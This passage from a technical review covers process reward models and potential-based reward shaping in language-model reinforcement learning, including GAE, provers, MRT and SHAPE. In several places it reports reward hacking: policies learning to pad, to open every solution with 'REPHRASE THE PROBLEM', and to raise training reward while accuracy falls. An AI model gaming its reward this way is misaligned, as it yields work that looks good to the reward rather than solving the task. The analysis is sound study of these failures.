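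Stopping is a special case because the real outcome replaces the PRM's score at the end. Suppose the model is ready to answer and would be right 80% of the time, but the PRM scores the prefix at 0.9 both before and after a filler step. The filler step gets a weight of zero, while answering gets R − 0.9, which averages −0.1. The update therefore favours the filler, even though it did not raise the PRM's score. If the trainer instead summed the differences, both choices would average −0.1 and the update would favour neither.

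PRMs rarely estimate V for the policy being trained, whatever kind of label they learn from. Some methods deliberately use a different model. Process advantage verifiers, for example, weight a step by the progress it makes for a second policy, called the prover. Other methods sample from the current policy, as VinePPO does when it estimates V from nine continuations at every reasoning step and uses the differences between successive estimates as advantages.

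Some trainers keep the outcome-based weight and add α times the difference to it. If Φ = V and the trainer does not normalise the weights, this multiplies the expected update by 1 + α without changing its direction, so a perfect potential can at most reduce noise. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH problems for 32 updates, estimating V by sampling four continuations from each of several points in a response. With α between 0.25 and 1, accuracy was within 3 percentage points of outcome-only GRPO, which fits this analysis, but with α = 5 it was 12.4 points lower.

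The large loss is harder to explain. The update kept pointing in nearly the same direction as a separately sampled estimate of the correct gradient, even as accuracy fell from 25% to 12% in one run. The team suggests that training over-optimised the reward. The separate estimate relied on continuations of limited length, so its agreement with the update doesn't prove the differences were true advantages.

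The team also tested differences between the scores of a frozen PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. With α = 0.5, accuracy was 0.9 points below outcome-only training, with an interval from −4.9 to +2.4, and with α = 5 it was 13.3 points below. These experiments had eight and five runs, respectively. The PRM scored responses at fixed token positions instead of the step boundaries it was trained on, which may have weakened it. The results show no sign that the differences helped, but the experiments are a weak test of what a PRM could do under better conditions.

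Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, reports a more complete failure. Wang trained language-model agents on multi-step tasks and rewarded each change in how accurately the agent predicted its next observation. These rewards could add at most 0.1 to an episode's total, while success at a household task earned 10. But the trainer weighted each step by its own normalised reward. When every attempt in a group failed, the small prediction rewards supplied most of the variation, and dividing by their standard deviation scaled them up to the size of any other normalised reward. All eleven runs with this setup collapsed, and on the household tasks the agents learned to predict almost perfectly but almost never succeeded. Removing only the division brought performance back to the level reached without the prediction reward. The potential here depended on the agent's own predictions,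 unlike a fixed PRM's scores, but in both cases a small limit on the total reward does not ensure a small effect on training.

### A padded solution under both rules

Suppose a question has a potential of 0.5. The model writes a useful step that raises the potential to 0.8, a padded step that leaves it at 0.8, and a mistaken step that lowers it to 0.3. It then gives a wrong answer, so the outcome reward is 0.

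| | Step 1, useful | Step 2, padding | Step 3, mistake | Step 4, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential before the step | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Potential after the step | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Weight if differences are summed | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Weight if each step gets its own difference | +0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

Summing penalizes the padding as severely as the mistake only because this attempt failed. If the potentials are accurate, 80% of attempts that reach the end of step 2 succeed, and in those the padding has a weight of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0. The same calculation gives averages of +0.3 for step 1 and −0.5 for step 3, so the two rules agree on average. Weighting each step by its own difference is attractive because it gives these values from a single attempt.

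Neither rule discourages this padding. A step that leaves the chance of success unchanged has an advantage of zero, so training gives a model that already pads no incentive to stop unless it runs out of tokens or there is a separate penalty for length.

Suppose the PRM mistakenly raises its score from 0.8 to 0.9 after the padding. If the trainer sums the differences, the weight on the padding is still −0.8 in this attempt and still averages zero. Only the weight on step 3 changes, to −0.9, and it would change by the same amount for any step the model might have written there. If the trainer instead gives each step only its own difference, the padding gets +0.1 every time, whether or not the answer is right. Step 3 then gets −0.6 instead of −0.5 as the PRM's score comes back down, but that extra penalty falls on whatever follows the padding, so it doesn't make the padding less likely.

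### Moving between the two with λ

Generalised advantage estimation, the method PPO normally uses to compute its weights, covers the range between these rules. Let δ_k be the potential difference for step k, with the outcome reward added at the last step. The weight on step k is

δ_k + λδ_{k+1} + λ²δ_{k+2} + …,

where λ is a number from 0 to 1. Schulman and colleagues interpret λ as an extra discount on rewards that have already been shaped. At λ = 0 each step gets only its own difference. At λ = 1 the differences telescope and leave R − Φ(s_{k−1}). Collecting the potentials gives the weight for any λ:

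λ^(K−k) R − Φ(s_{k−1}) + (1 − λ)[Φ(s_k) + λΦ(s_{k+1}) + … + λ^(K−1−k) Φ(s_{K−1})].

The PRM affects the expected update only through the last term, which goes to zero as λ approaches 1. In the example above, the weight on the padded step is 0 at λ = 0, about −0.33 at λ = 0.5, −0.69 at λ = 0.9 and −0.8 at λ = 1. A lower λ makes the weights less noisy but more affected by the PRM's errors.

A high λ gives less protection the longer an error lasts. If padding inflates the score by 0.1 for the next n positions, the error adds 0.1 × (1 − λ^n) to the padding's weight. With λ = 0.95, an error that lasts one step adds only 0.005, but one that lasts twenty steps adds 0.064. If the trainer applies λ to tokens instead of steps, an error that lasts a hundred tokens, about a paragraph, adds 0.099. That is almost as much as own-step weighting (λ = 0) would add, even though 0.95 looks close to full summation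 (λ = 1).

The formula assumes that the PRM replaces PPO's critic. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, do this with IPVRM, a model trained to score prefixes by their eventual success. They use generalised advantage estimation for the tokens the language model wrote, and one-step differences for likely tokens it could have written instead, because those have no later rewards to sum.

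### What a baseline can still improve

A potential that cancels from the expected update can still change how quickly a model learns, because it changes the noise. From a prefix with a chance of success V, a weight of R − b has an average square of

V(1 − V) + (V − b)².

When V = 0.8, the mean squared advantage is 0.80 with no baseline, 0.25 with a group average of 0.5, and 0.16 with an accurate potential of 0.8. If a PRM wrongly scores the prefix at 0.1, the figure rises to 0.65, far worse than with the group average, which GRPO already computes. *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on circuit design, states more generally that a potential reduces variance if it correlates with the return and otherwise adds variance without adding bias.

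The added noise can hurt performance. *Beyond Imitation* reports results for four language models, each trained on a token-level reward with and without a potential term. The paper proves that this term leaves the expected update unchanged, yet keeping it lowered the models' win rates by 1.8 to 8.9 percentage points across three tests of instruction following. The paper attributes the drop to noise in the potential.

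Singh and colleagues compared the two uses of a potential directly. They trained a small critic to predict the chance of success from the language model's internal activations, and used it either as a baseline, R − Φ, or to give each segment of text its own difference. Over 24 paired runs with the same number of generated tokens, the baseline version finished 0.7 points ahead of outcome-only GRPO, and the difference version finished 0.4 points behind, with an interval that included zero. Fitting the critic increased training time by almost a quarter. At equal training time, both versions trailed outcome-only GRPO, the baseline version by 0.7 points and the difference version by 1.2.

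Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that each keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward for each action in each state. One learner receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value in state s. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amounts.

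For example, suppose Φ is 0.5 in one state and 0.8 in the next, there is no task reward, and γ = 1. The shaped learner's Q-values start at zero, and the other learner's start at Φ. The shaped learner's error is the shaping reward, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The other learner's error is also 0.3, because it predicted 0.5 and the next state is worth 0.8. The two learners' Q-values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their Q-values behaves identically in both learners.

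Shaping therefore works like a starting guess at the values, and Wiewiora warned that when an agent must find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search take exponentially long. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the initial Q-values limit how useful even a perfect potential can be. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cautions that shaping and setting initial values are equivalent only under unrealistically strict conditions, such as a fixed sequence of samples.

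When PPO trains a language model, its critic plays a role similar to that of a table of Q-values. *PROMPTMINER* (2025) proves that if the critic's predictions shift by −Φ when shaping is added, generalised advantage estimation gives each sample the same weight as it would without shaping, for every λ. A new critic trained on shaped rewards is thus equivalent to one trained on the unshaped rewards that starts from the PRM's score and learns a correction to it. This could help early in training, when the critic predicts poorly, but the PRM adds nothing once the critic predicts well.

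Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential affects learning speed. They trained PPO agents to cross a grid while seeing only a small area around them, and scored each run by its average success rate over training. On a task with a line of lava and one gap, agents averaged 0.56 without shaping. A potential based on the shortest path around the lava, which guides agents to the gap, raised this to 0.84. One based on straight-line distance, which doesn't guide them there, gave 0.45, which was not reliably different from no shaping. The results differed even though both potentials leave the best policy essentially unchanged.

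Shaping also increased deaths early in training. During the first 500,000 steps, 53% of episodes with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. The potential was negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where it was zero, so falling into lava halfway across earned about +0.5 at once, while the best step forward earned about +0.12. The shaping rewards still added up to the same total for a death and a success, but an agent with a poorly trained critic responds to immediate rewards. PRM scores are usually positive, so ending a response would instead subtract the whole potential at once, which could make stopping look bad early in training if λ is below 1.

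On an easier task without lava, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential and the narrower view never learned, although every unshaped run did. These agents used γ = 0.99, which gave them a small bonus for each step they stood still. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential to turn that bonus into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown. Grid agents differ greatly from language models, so the sizes of these effects may not transfer.

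### Where each method belongs

The table sorts methods by how they use the difference to weight a step. It includes *PGPO* (2026), which estimates potentials for multi-step agents from the results of a group of attempts and turns the one-step differences in potential into advantages.

| Method | Use of the difference | Effect on the expected update |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping with a return-to-go for each step | Summed | None, but the noise changes |
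| Shaping in plain GRPO | Summed | None, and the noise stays the same |
| *TACO* | One difference, applied to the whole response | Favours responses in which the probe improves |
| Delta | Summed, but each difference is credited one step early | Favours high-scoring steps, as own-step weighting does |
| IPVRM, tokens the model wrote | Between the two, set by λ | Scores matter more as λ falls |
| IPVRM, alternative tokens | Own step | Favours tokens that raise the score |
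| VinePPO | Own step | Close to outcome-only, with sampling noise |
| Sampled differences in Singh and colleagues | Own step, added to the outcome weight | Close to a scaled outcome-only update if the estimates are accurate |
| PRM differences in Singh and colleagues | Own step, added to the outcome weight | Favours steps that raise the PRM's score |
| *PGPO* | Own step | Depends on how well the group results estimate V |
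| Process advantage verifiers | Own step, added to the outcome weight | Favours steps that help the prover |
| Prediction reward in Wang | Own step, after normalisation | Favours steps that improve prediction |

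## Progress measured under a second model

When a trainer weights each step by its own difference, what the model learns depends on whose chance of success the potential measures. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rewarding Progress* that the potential should measure the chance of a model other than the one being trained. A step then earns reward for making the problem easier for this second policy, the prover, even if the model in training goes on to fail. On competition mathematics, this raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points over training on outcomes alone, compared with gains of only 1 or 2 points in earlier work with automatically labelled PRMs.

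### The reward for a step

Write π for the policy in training and μ for the prover, and let V^π(s) and V^μ(s) be their chances of finishing correctly from prefix s. The advantage of step k under the prover is

A^μ = V^μ(s_k) − V^μ(s_{k−1}),

which is a potential difference with Φ = V^μ. Setlur and colleagues add it to the usual outcome term:

Q^π + αA^μ.

Q^π is the policy's own chance of success after the step, V^π(s_k), and α is the weight on the prover's advantage, A^μ. In reinforcement learning, the trainer can replace Q^π with the outcome R of each attempt, because R equals Q^π on average. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a network trained to predict V^μ for any prefix. The difference between its successive predictions gives an estimate of A^μ.

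If a step raises the prover's chance of success from 30% to 50%, but the policy then makes a mistake and fails, outcome-only training makes every step of that attempt less likely. With α = 5, the step instead gets a bonus of 5 × 0.2 = 1, the same as the reward for a correct answer. Setlur and colleagues see this as the main benefit of PAVs, since the policy can learn promising first steps before it can complete the solution.

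### Why the change and not the value

The case for rewarding advantages begins with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each with several candidate steps and discards all but the best. The 2025 conference version of *Rewarding Progress* gives an example in which the search starts from two prefixes and keeps two extensions. The table shows the policy's chance of success after each candidate step and, in brackets, how much the step changed it.

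| | Chance before | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prefix | 0.60 | 0.55 (−0.05) | 0.50 (−0.10) | 0.70 (+0.10) |
| Second prefix | 0.30 | 0.50 (+0.20) | 0.35 (+0.05) | 0.25 (−0.05) |

Ranking by value keeps the extensions at 0.70 and 0.55, both from the first prefix. It keeps the 0.55 extension even though that step reduced the chance of success, and discards the step that gained 0.20. Adding α times the advantage to the value ranks the discarded step above the 0.55 extension for any α above 0.2. With α = 0.5, which the team used for its two smaller models, the discarded step scores 0.60 and the 0.55 extension scores 0.525.

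The prefix at 0.55 is still more likely to lead to a correct answer than the one at 0.50, so preferring the latter makes sense only if it helps keep different approaches open. The example also does not carry over to policy gradients, which compare steps from the same prefix. For those steps, the value and the advantage differ by V(s_{k−1}), which is only a baseline.

The argument more relevant to training is that rewarding the prover's chance of success also rewards useless steps. Suppose the prover can solve a problem 95% of the time, both before and after the policy restates the question. The restatement has a value of 0.95 but an advantage of zero. When trained with the reward Q^π + αQ^μ, where Q^μ is the prover's chance of success after the step, the policy learned to open every solution with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Several training runs ended this way. The paper describes policies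 that only rephrased questions and did not solve them, but its sample outputs continue with a hurried calculation, and at least one reaches the right answer.

The conference version reports a similar collapse with a fixed PRM that predicted the starting policy's own chance of success. Test accuracy fell quickly while the training reward kept rising.

Setlur and colleagues attribute the benefit of subtracting the earlier value to lower noise, because the rewards with and without the subtraction give the same update when the trainer can evaluate every possible step exactly. Another possible cause is that the trainer summed the values over later steps, which would have directly rewarded padding. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that maximising a sum of Q^μ can select the wrong policy even without noise. In their counterexample, the selected policy's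 expected reward is at least 1/3 lower than the best policy's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What cancels, and how the method avoids it

The prover has to differ from the policy, because adding α times the policy's own advantage just multiplies the outcome-only update by 1 + α. VinePPO uses the policy's own advantages, so Setlur and colleagues expected smaller gains from it.

A separate prover is not enough either if the trainer sums the prover's advantages over each response. If the final value is the outcome R, the sum telescopes to R − V^μ(s_0), which is correctness minus a constant for each question. In expectation, this is the standard performance difference lemma, which Jia and colleagues use to show that any policy's advantage is a valid process reward. They prove that a policy that nearly maximises the summed advantages also nearly maximises correctness, even if the advantages are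 approximate. Because this holds for any prover, the choice of prover cannot matter. If the trainer adds α times the sum to the outcome reward, the total for each response is (1 + α)R − αV^μ(s_0), so training again depends only on the outcome.

Setlur and colleagues keep the prover's influence by fixing the prefixes. Their objective is the correctness of π plus

α × Σ_k E[A^μ of step k], with s_{k−1} drawn from π' and step k drawn from π,

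where π' is the policy before the update. The new policy chooses each next step but has no effect on which prefixes come up, so a step receives no credit or blame for the prover's later gains and losses. After the update, the trainer samples new prefixes and holds those fixed in turn. The result is the own-step weighting of the previous section.

This choice gives up policy invariance. With α = 5, a step that raises the prover's chance of success by 3 points and leaves the policy's unchanged gets a weight of 5 × 0.03 = 0.15, while a step that leaves the prover's chance unchanged and raises the policy's by 10 points gets 0.10. Whether the update helps therefore depends on how well the prover's progress predicts the policy's. The process term also has the same form as Delta's, so it is not necessarily the gradient of any fixed objective.

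### Which provers help

A prover that can finish from any prefix has an advantage near zero at almost every step, and so does one that can never finish. Setlur and colleagues call a prover complementary if it distinguishes the steps the policy is likely to take without ranking them too differently from the policy. Their Theorem 3.1 gives a lower bound on the improvement from one small update with α = 1:

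improvement ≥ c × (E[Var(A^μ)] + E[A^μ A^π]).

The variance and the average product are computed over the steps π might take from a prefix, then averaged over prefixes. The constant c is positive and proportional to the learning rate. The variance measures how sharply the prover distinguishes steps, and the product measures how well the prover aligns with the policy. The theorem assumes exact values and a policy with separate parameters for every prefix. On this account, a weak prover can improve a stronger policy because neither term depends on how often the prover succeeds overall.

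However, the variance term overstates the guaranteed improvement. Suppose π is equally likely to succeed after every step it might take from some prefix. Changing the probabilities of those steps then doesn't change its success rate, however much they differ under the prover, but the bound still includes the prover's variance there as improvement. The proof in the 2024 version has a sign error. After bounding the normalising constant, it has the new probabilities minus the old ones, when it should have the old minus the new.

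A direct calculation gives a different result. A small update multiplies the probability of each step by about 1 + c(A^π + αA^μ − αE[A^μ]). The average of A^π under the old probabilities is zero, so under the new ones it becomes

c × (Var(A^π) + αE[A^μ A^π]).

The first term is the gain from outcome-only training, and the prover contributes only the second. That term equals α times the correlation between the two advantages times the standard deviation of each. A prover therefore needs both properties that Setlur and colleagues identified, but their effects multiply rather than add. A prover that distinguishes strongly between steps but ranks them backwards does harm, and no prover can produce an immediate gain at a prefix where the policy's own advantages are all zero. A prover might still help there over many updates by moving the policy towards prefixes from which it can later learn to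 finish.

The paper's suggested starting point is a best-of-K prover, which samples K solutions from the policy and succeeds if any is correct. Its chance of success is

V^μ = 1 − (1 − V^π)^K.

When V^π is around 1/K or less, the team shows that the best-of-K prover increases the variance term by a factor of order K² and worsens alignment by a factor of at most order K. But V^μ always rises with V^π, so at any given prefix the prover ranks the steps in the same order as the policy's own chances of success. For very small V^π, V^μ is close to K × V^π, and the prover's advantage is K times the policy's own. The prover does change the emphasis between prefixes, moving effort from easy problems to hard ones. With K = 4, a step that raises the policy's chance of success from 2% to 4% has a prover advantage of 0.073, while one that raises it from 80% to 90% has an advantage of 0.0015.

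*Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this formula to avoid needing a trained verifier. It estimates V^π by sampling from the current policy, converts the estimate to V^μ, and uses the differences in V^μ between successive segments of a response.

In the team's beam-search experiments, provers of intermediate strength worked best. For a 2-billion-parameter model, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than a 27-billion-parameter one.

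### A hidden sequence

Setlur and colleagues first tested the training method on an artificial task with exact values, so that errors in a learned verifier could not affect the result. A small network generated ten tokens from a vocabulary of fifteen and received a reward of 1 only if the output contained a hidden sequence, such as 3 6 0 3 5. The prover was a hand-written rule with a single number controlling its strength. It favoured the next correct token whenever the latest tokens matched the start of the hidden sequence.

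The network started out imitating a prover of strength 5. Trained with the advantages of a prover of strength 10 and α = 1, it reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 1,000 updates, while outcome-only training needed more than 10,000. Only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped, because the advantages of weaker and stronger provers were close to zero at most prefixes. After 100 updates, the chance that at least one of N samples was correct grew five times faster with N than it did under outcome-only training.

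The experiment is good evidence that prover strength matters, but weaker evidence of how much benefit to expect in practice, because the prover's rule contains the hidden sequence. The prover's advantages therefore reveal the answer one token at a time, while the outcome reward provides no information until the network happens to write the whole sequence.

### The Gemma experiments

The main experiments used Google's Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (2B and 9B). The team fine-tuned them on MATH, then on correct sampled solutions, and then trained them with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method for reinforcement learning. The 2B model trained for 10,000 updates and the 9B model for 5,000, with responses of up to 512 tokens. The team used a validation set to choose α, which was 5 for the 2B model and 3 for the 9B.

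| | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy with PAV, three runs | 25.8% | 55.7% |
| Gain over the model before reinforcement learning | 11 points | 15 points |
| Gain over outcome-only training | more than 7 points | more than 7 points |
| Speed of reaching outcome-only accuracy | 6 times faster | 5 times faster |

The learning curve for the 9B model shows a slightly smaller gain over outcome-only training, of 6 points. The three runs with each model finished within 0.3 points of one another. Because the test set has only 500 problems, an accuracy near 26% has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of problems, but this is unlikely to explain a gain of 7 points. The gain also did not depend on one precise value of α, since most values between 0.5 and 6 beat outcome-only training.

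The PAV-trained 2B model's chance of solving a problem at least once in N attempts was also over 7 points higher than the outcome-only model's for every N up to 128. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-only model did worse than the fine-tuned model did before reinforcement learning, which suggests that its solutions had become too similar. These results support the claim that PAVs help a model explore.

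The speed figures count training updates and leave out the compute used for the verifier. To train PAVs, the team collected more than 300,000 prefixes for each base model and sampled 20 continuations from each prefix, or about 6 million per model. If each update used one batch of 32 responses, the whole 2B training run used only 320,000 responses. Many of the continuations were shorter than full responses, and the team could reuse a PAV in several runs, but a single run with a new PAV would probably take more total compute than outcome-only training.

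The team compared a 2B prover and a 9B prover for both models, and the 2B prover gave better results even when used to train the 9B model. The policy overtook both provers within a few updates, but the PAVs continued to improve the results even though they stayed fixed throughout training. A prover can therefore remain useful after the policy overtakes it, as long as the steps that help the prover also tend to help the policy. Setlur and colleagues expected that updating the prover during training would work even better but did not test this. Later work on retraining scorers takes up the question.

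One attempted fix for the strong prover was to discount its success according to the number of steps it still needed, so that a useful step would count even if the prover was sure to succeed eventually. The discounted 9B prover still did worse than the plain 2B prover in training the 2B model. The paper explains that a strong prover tends to start a new solution rather than continue the policy's, so it needs about the same number of steps from any prefix.

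### Tests by other teams

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, built their own version of the prover method and used it to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find a path through a star-shaped graph from its centre to a given endpoint. On graphs with three branches of three nodes, the model started with a success rate of about 20% and learned to solve the task with both the prover method and outcome-only training. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, its success rate started at zero and stayed at zero with both methods.

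The policy never learned the task, even with capable provers. The team built two provers as best-of-4 versions of models that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, and these provers gave non-zero advantages at about 50% and 60% of steps. The policy's responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words that filled the available context. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too poorly aligned with the policy.

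Their result agrees with the calculation above, in which a prover gives no immediate gain if the policy's own advantages are all zero. The provers may also have been too strong. If all the hard graphs were equally difficult, taking the best of four attempts would raise a success rate of 65% to about 98%, and one of 85% to nearly 100%. With such a prover, a wrong final answer lowers the chance of success from almost 1 to 0, which brings a large penalty, while filler gets zero reward. A policy that always answers wrongly could then do better by not answering, which might explain the repetition.

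The model did learn to solve the hard graphs with outcome-only training when easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, were mixed into the training data. For problems far beyond a model's current ability, adding easier examples may be a better first choice than using a prover.

This experiment does not contradict the Gemma results, because the Gemma models could already solve some of their training problems. It also estimated the prover's success from sampled continuations instead of training a PAV. Singh and colleagues found no benefit from step differences on MATH, but they also did not test the method directly, because they used the policy's own chance of success or a general-purpose PRM instead of a chosen prover. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) still uses the PAV formula as a baseline for its own reward. But the evidence for a 7-point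 gain comes mainly from the original team's experiments, which used two models from one family, short responses and a single mathematics benchmark.

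## Potentials measured by sampling, probing or proof checking

A learned verifier such as a PAV predicts the chance of success from a prefix, but several methods measure that chance directly. They stop the model partway through a response, check how often it reaches the right answer from there, and use that success rate as the potential. The measurement reflects the current model's abilities and avoids a PRM's systematic errors. But it is noisy, and the versions that use less compute measure something other than the chance of eventual success.

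### Completions and forced answers

The trainer cuts a response into segments of one or more steps. At each boundary, it has the model continue from the prefix to produce m answers. The potential is the fraction of these answers that are correct, as in *Math-Shepherd*'s soft labels. The trainer then takes the difference between the potentials at neighbouring boundaries.

There are two main ways to collect the answers. One, used in *Segment Policy Optimization*, is to let the model continue reasoning to the end, so Φ estimates V and the difference estimates the true advantage. The other is to cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach in a method called MRT, and *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) developed it further.

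Forced answers take much less compute, but they undervalue a segment that prepares for later work. Suppose one segment sets up the right equation but leaves a long calculation. After it, the model would finish correctly 60% of the time but could answer correctly at once only 20% of the time. Another segment writes down a plausible guess, after which the model would finish correctly 55% of the time and could answer correctly at once 50% of the time. If the trainer adds 0.3 times the potential difference to the outcome reward, the first segment's weight averages 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.66 and the second's averages 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.70, before subtracting their shared baseline. The update then favours the guess, although it leads to fewer correct answers.

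### How noise moves credit between neighbours

If the true success rate is p, the estimate Φ from m samples has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). *Segment Policy Optimization* uses four or nine samples per estimate, so the difference between two independent estimates can have a standard deviation of up to 0.35 with four samples or 0.24 with nine.

Each estimate enters two neighbouring differences, with opposite signs. Suppose the true success rate is 0.5 at three successive boundaries, but six of the eight answers sampled at the middle one are correct. The segment before that boundary gets +0.25 and the segment after it gets −0.25, although neither changed the true success rate. When all the estimates have the same variance, the noise in neighbouring differences has a correlation of −0.5. Summing the differences cancels the error at the middle boundary, but weighting each segment by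 its difference gives both segments the wrong weight.

These errors average out over many attempts because fresh samples are as likely to overrate one segment as another, whereas a PRM that overrates a certain kind of filler will overrate it every time. Sampled differences can also be less noisy than the outcome reward. When p barely changes across a segment, the difference has a variance of 2p(1 − p)/m, compared with p(1 − p) for a single outcome minus an exact baseline. The two variances are equal at m = 2, and with eight samples per estimate the difference has a quarter of the outcome reward's variance.

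The averaging fails once someone selects segments by their estimates. Suppose the success rate is 0.3 both before and after a segment. With eight samples, the first estimate will be 0 or 1/8 about 26% of the time. Those low estimates average 0.10, but the next estimate, from new samples, averages 0.30. Anyone who looks only at segments that start from a low measured potential will see an average gain of 0.20, even though the success rate did not change.

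### Progress between episodes of thinking

Qu and colleagues developed MRT for models that think at length before answering. They divided each model's thinking into episodes, starting a new one at phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". In a study of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, they stopped the model after different numbers of episodes, told it that time was up and recorded its answer. On problems where the model wrote more than 40 episodes, further episodes often did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several answers often worked better than letting the model continue.

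The paper describes this waste as cumulative regret, which is the gap between the accuracy of the best achievable policy and that of the model's forced answers, added up over episodes. The best policy is unknown, so MRT instead rewards progress, the forced-answer success rate after an episode minus the rate before it. As with PAVs, the objective takes the prefixes from an earlier version of the policy, so each episode gets credit only for its own progress. This matters because the progress of all episodes adds up to the final success rate minus the initial one, which is the same whether the model finds the answer early or late, while cumulative regret is lower if the model finds it early.

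One version of MRT filters the model's own responses and trains the model to imitate those that pass. It estimates the success rate at each prefix from 20 samples, keeps the prefix with the most total progress, and requires a correct answer to follow. The filter partly favors prefixes whose estimates are high by chance. If ten prefixes all had a true success rate of 0.5, the highest estimate would average about 0.67.

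The reinforcement-learning version departs further from the definition. For each question, the model writes a partial response up to a randomly chosen boundary, s_j. It then writes several full continuations from there, and the trainer also collects forced answers at s_j. Since the forced answers measure only the shared prefix, the progress of a continuation is its outcome minus that potential, R − Φ(s_j), and its weight is

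R + α(R − Φ(s_j)) = (1 + α)R − αΦ(s_j).

Φ(s_j) is only a baseline here, so the expected update is 1 + α times the outcome-only update from the same prefix. The usual GRPO normalisation would remove the factor of 1 + α. Qu and colleagues also describe normalising the continuations and forced answers as one group. If the trainer updates on the forced answers too, the model could learn to stop when further thinking does not help, which might explain some of the token savings.

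Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, MRT raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 44.9% to 47.1%, compared with 46.0% for outcome-only GRPO. For DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 55.9% with MRT and 55.0% with GRPO. The paper's headline two- to threefold gain is the ratio of MRT's small improvements to GRPO's. The savings in tokens were larger, as the GRPO-trained 1.5B model needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the MRT-trained one to reach the same majority-vote accuracy. An explicit length penalty shortened DeepScaleR's responses more, but lowered its accuracy to 50.8%.

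### A tax on long segments

MRT contains no direct charge for length. SHAPE adds one by making the discount depend on how long a segment is. The weight on segment k is

R + α[γ_kΦ(s_k) − Φ(s_{k−1})],

with α = 0.3 and

γ_k = max(γ_min, 1 − (L_k/L_ref)(1 − γ_min)).

L_k is the segment's length in tokens, and L_ref is a reference length that the developer chooses. With γ_min = 0.9, the discount falls linearly from 1 for a very short segment to 0.9 at L_ref, and stays at 0.9 for longer segments. The potentials come from eight forced answers at each boundary.

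The bracketed term separates into a gain and what Ai and colleagues call a reasoning tax:

[Φ(s_k) − Φ(s_{k−1})] − (1 − γ_k)Φ(s_k).

The paper's main text approximates the tax using the potential before the segment, but the expression above is exact. The table gives some examples.

| Segment | Potential before → after | Gain | Tax | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short, useful | 0.2 → 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.00 | +0.30 |
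| Reference length, useful | 0.2 → 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | +0.25 |
| Reference length, useful | 0.6 → 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.09 | +0.21 |
| Reference length, padding | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Reference length, padding | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The method therefore penalizes padding when the model could already answer, but not when every forced answer is wrong. The trainer cuts each response into a fixed number of segments, eight for the 1.5B models and sixteen for a 4B model, so a longer response has longer segments. The penalty grows with segment length until the segments reach the reference length. It is small compared with the reward for a correct answer. After multiplication by α, it lowers a segment's weight by at most 0.03, about as much as a drop of three percentage points in the chance of success would.

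A discount that varies with length stops the potentials from cancelling. Ai and colleagues deliberately give up policy invariance, arguing that the original objective is flawed because it does not account for token use. They prove that every correct response gets a higher total reward than every wrong one if α is below 0.5. Their proof counts the outcome reward once per segment, but the same separation holds for the weights of individual segments. With α = 0.3, a segment in a correct response gets at least 0.7 and one in a wrong response gets at most 0.3. This separation does not ensure that training favours the segment most likely to lead to a correct answer, as the earlier choice between an equation and a guess shows.

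The paper also derives a minimum of 0.875 for γ_min. Below that, a long segment that raises the potential from 7/8 to 1 would get a negative shaping reward. But the threshold depends on the number of samples. With sixteen forced answers it would be 15/16, and the paper's own setting of 0.9 would be too low. The sign of the reward also matters less than the paper implies, because Φ(s_{k−1}) is only a baseline. Setting γ_min to 0.7 did shorten responses by more than a quarter on two tests, but it also caused what the paper calls a collapse in performance. The paper also gives a more direct explanation for this, which is that penalizing long segments heavily leads the model to stop reasoning too early.

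### The claim that MRT rewards detours

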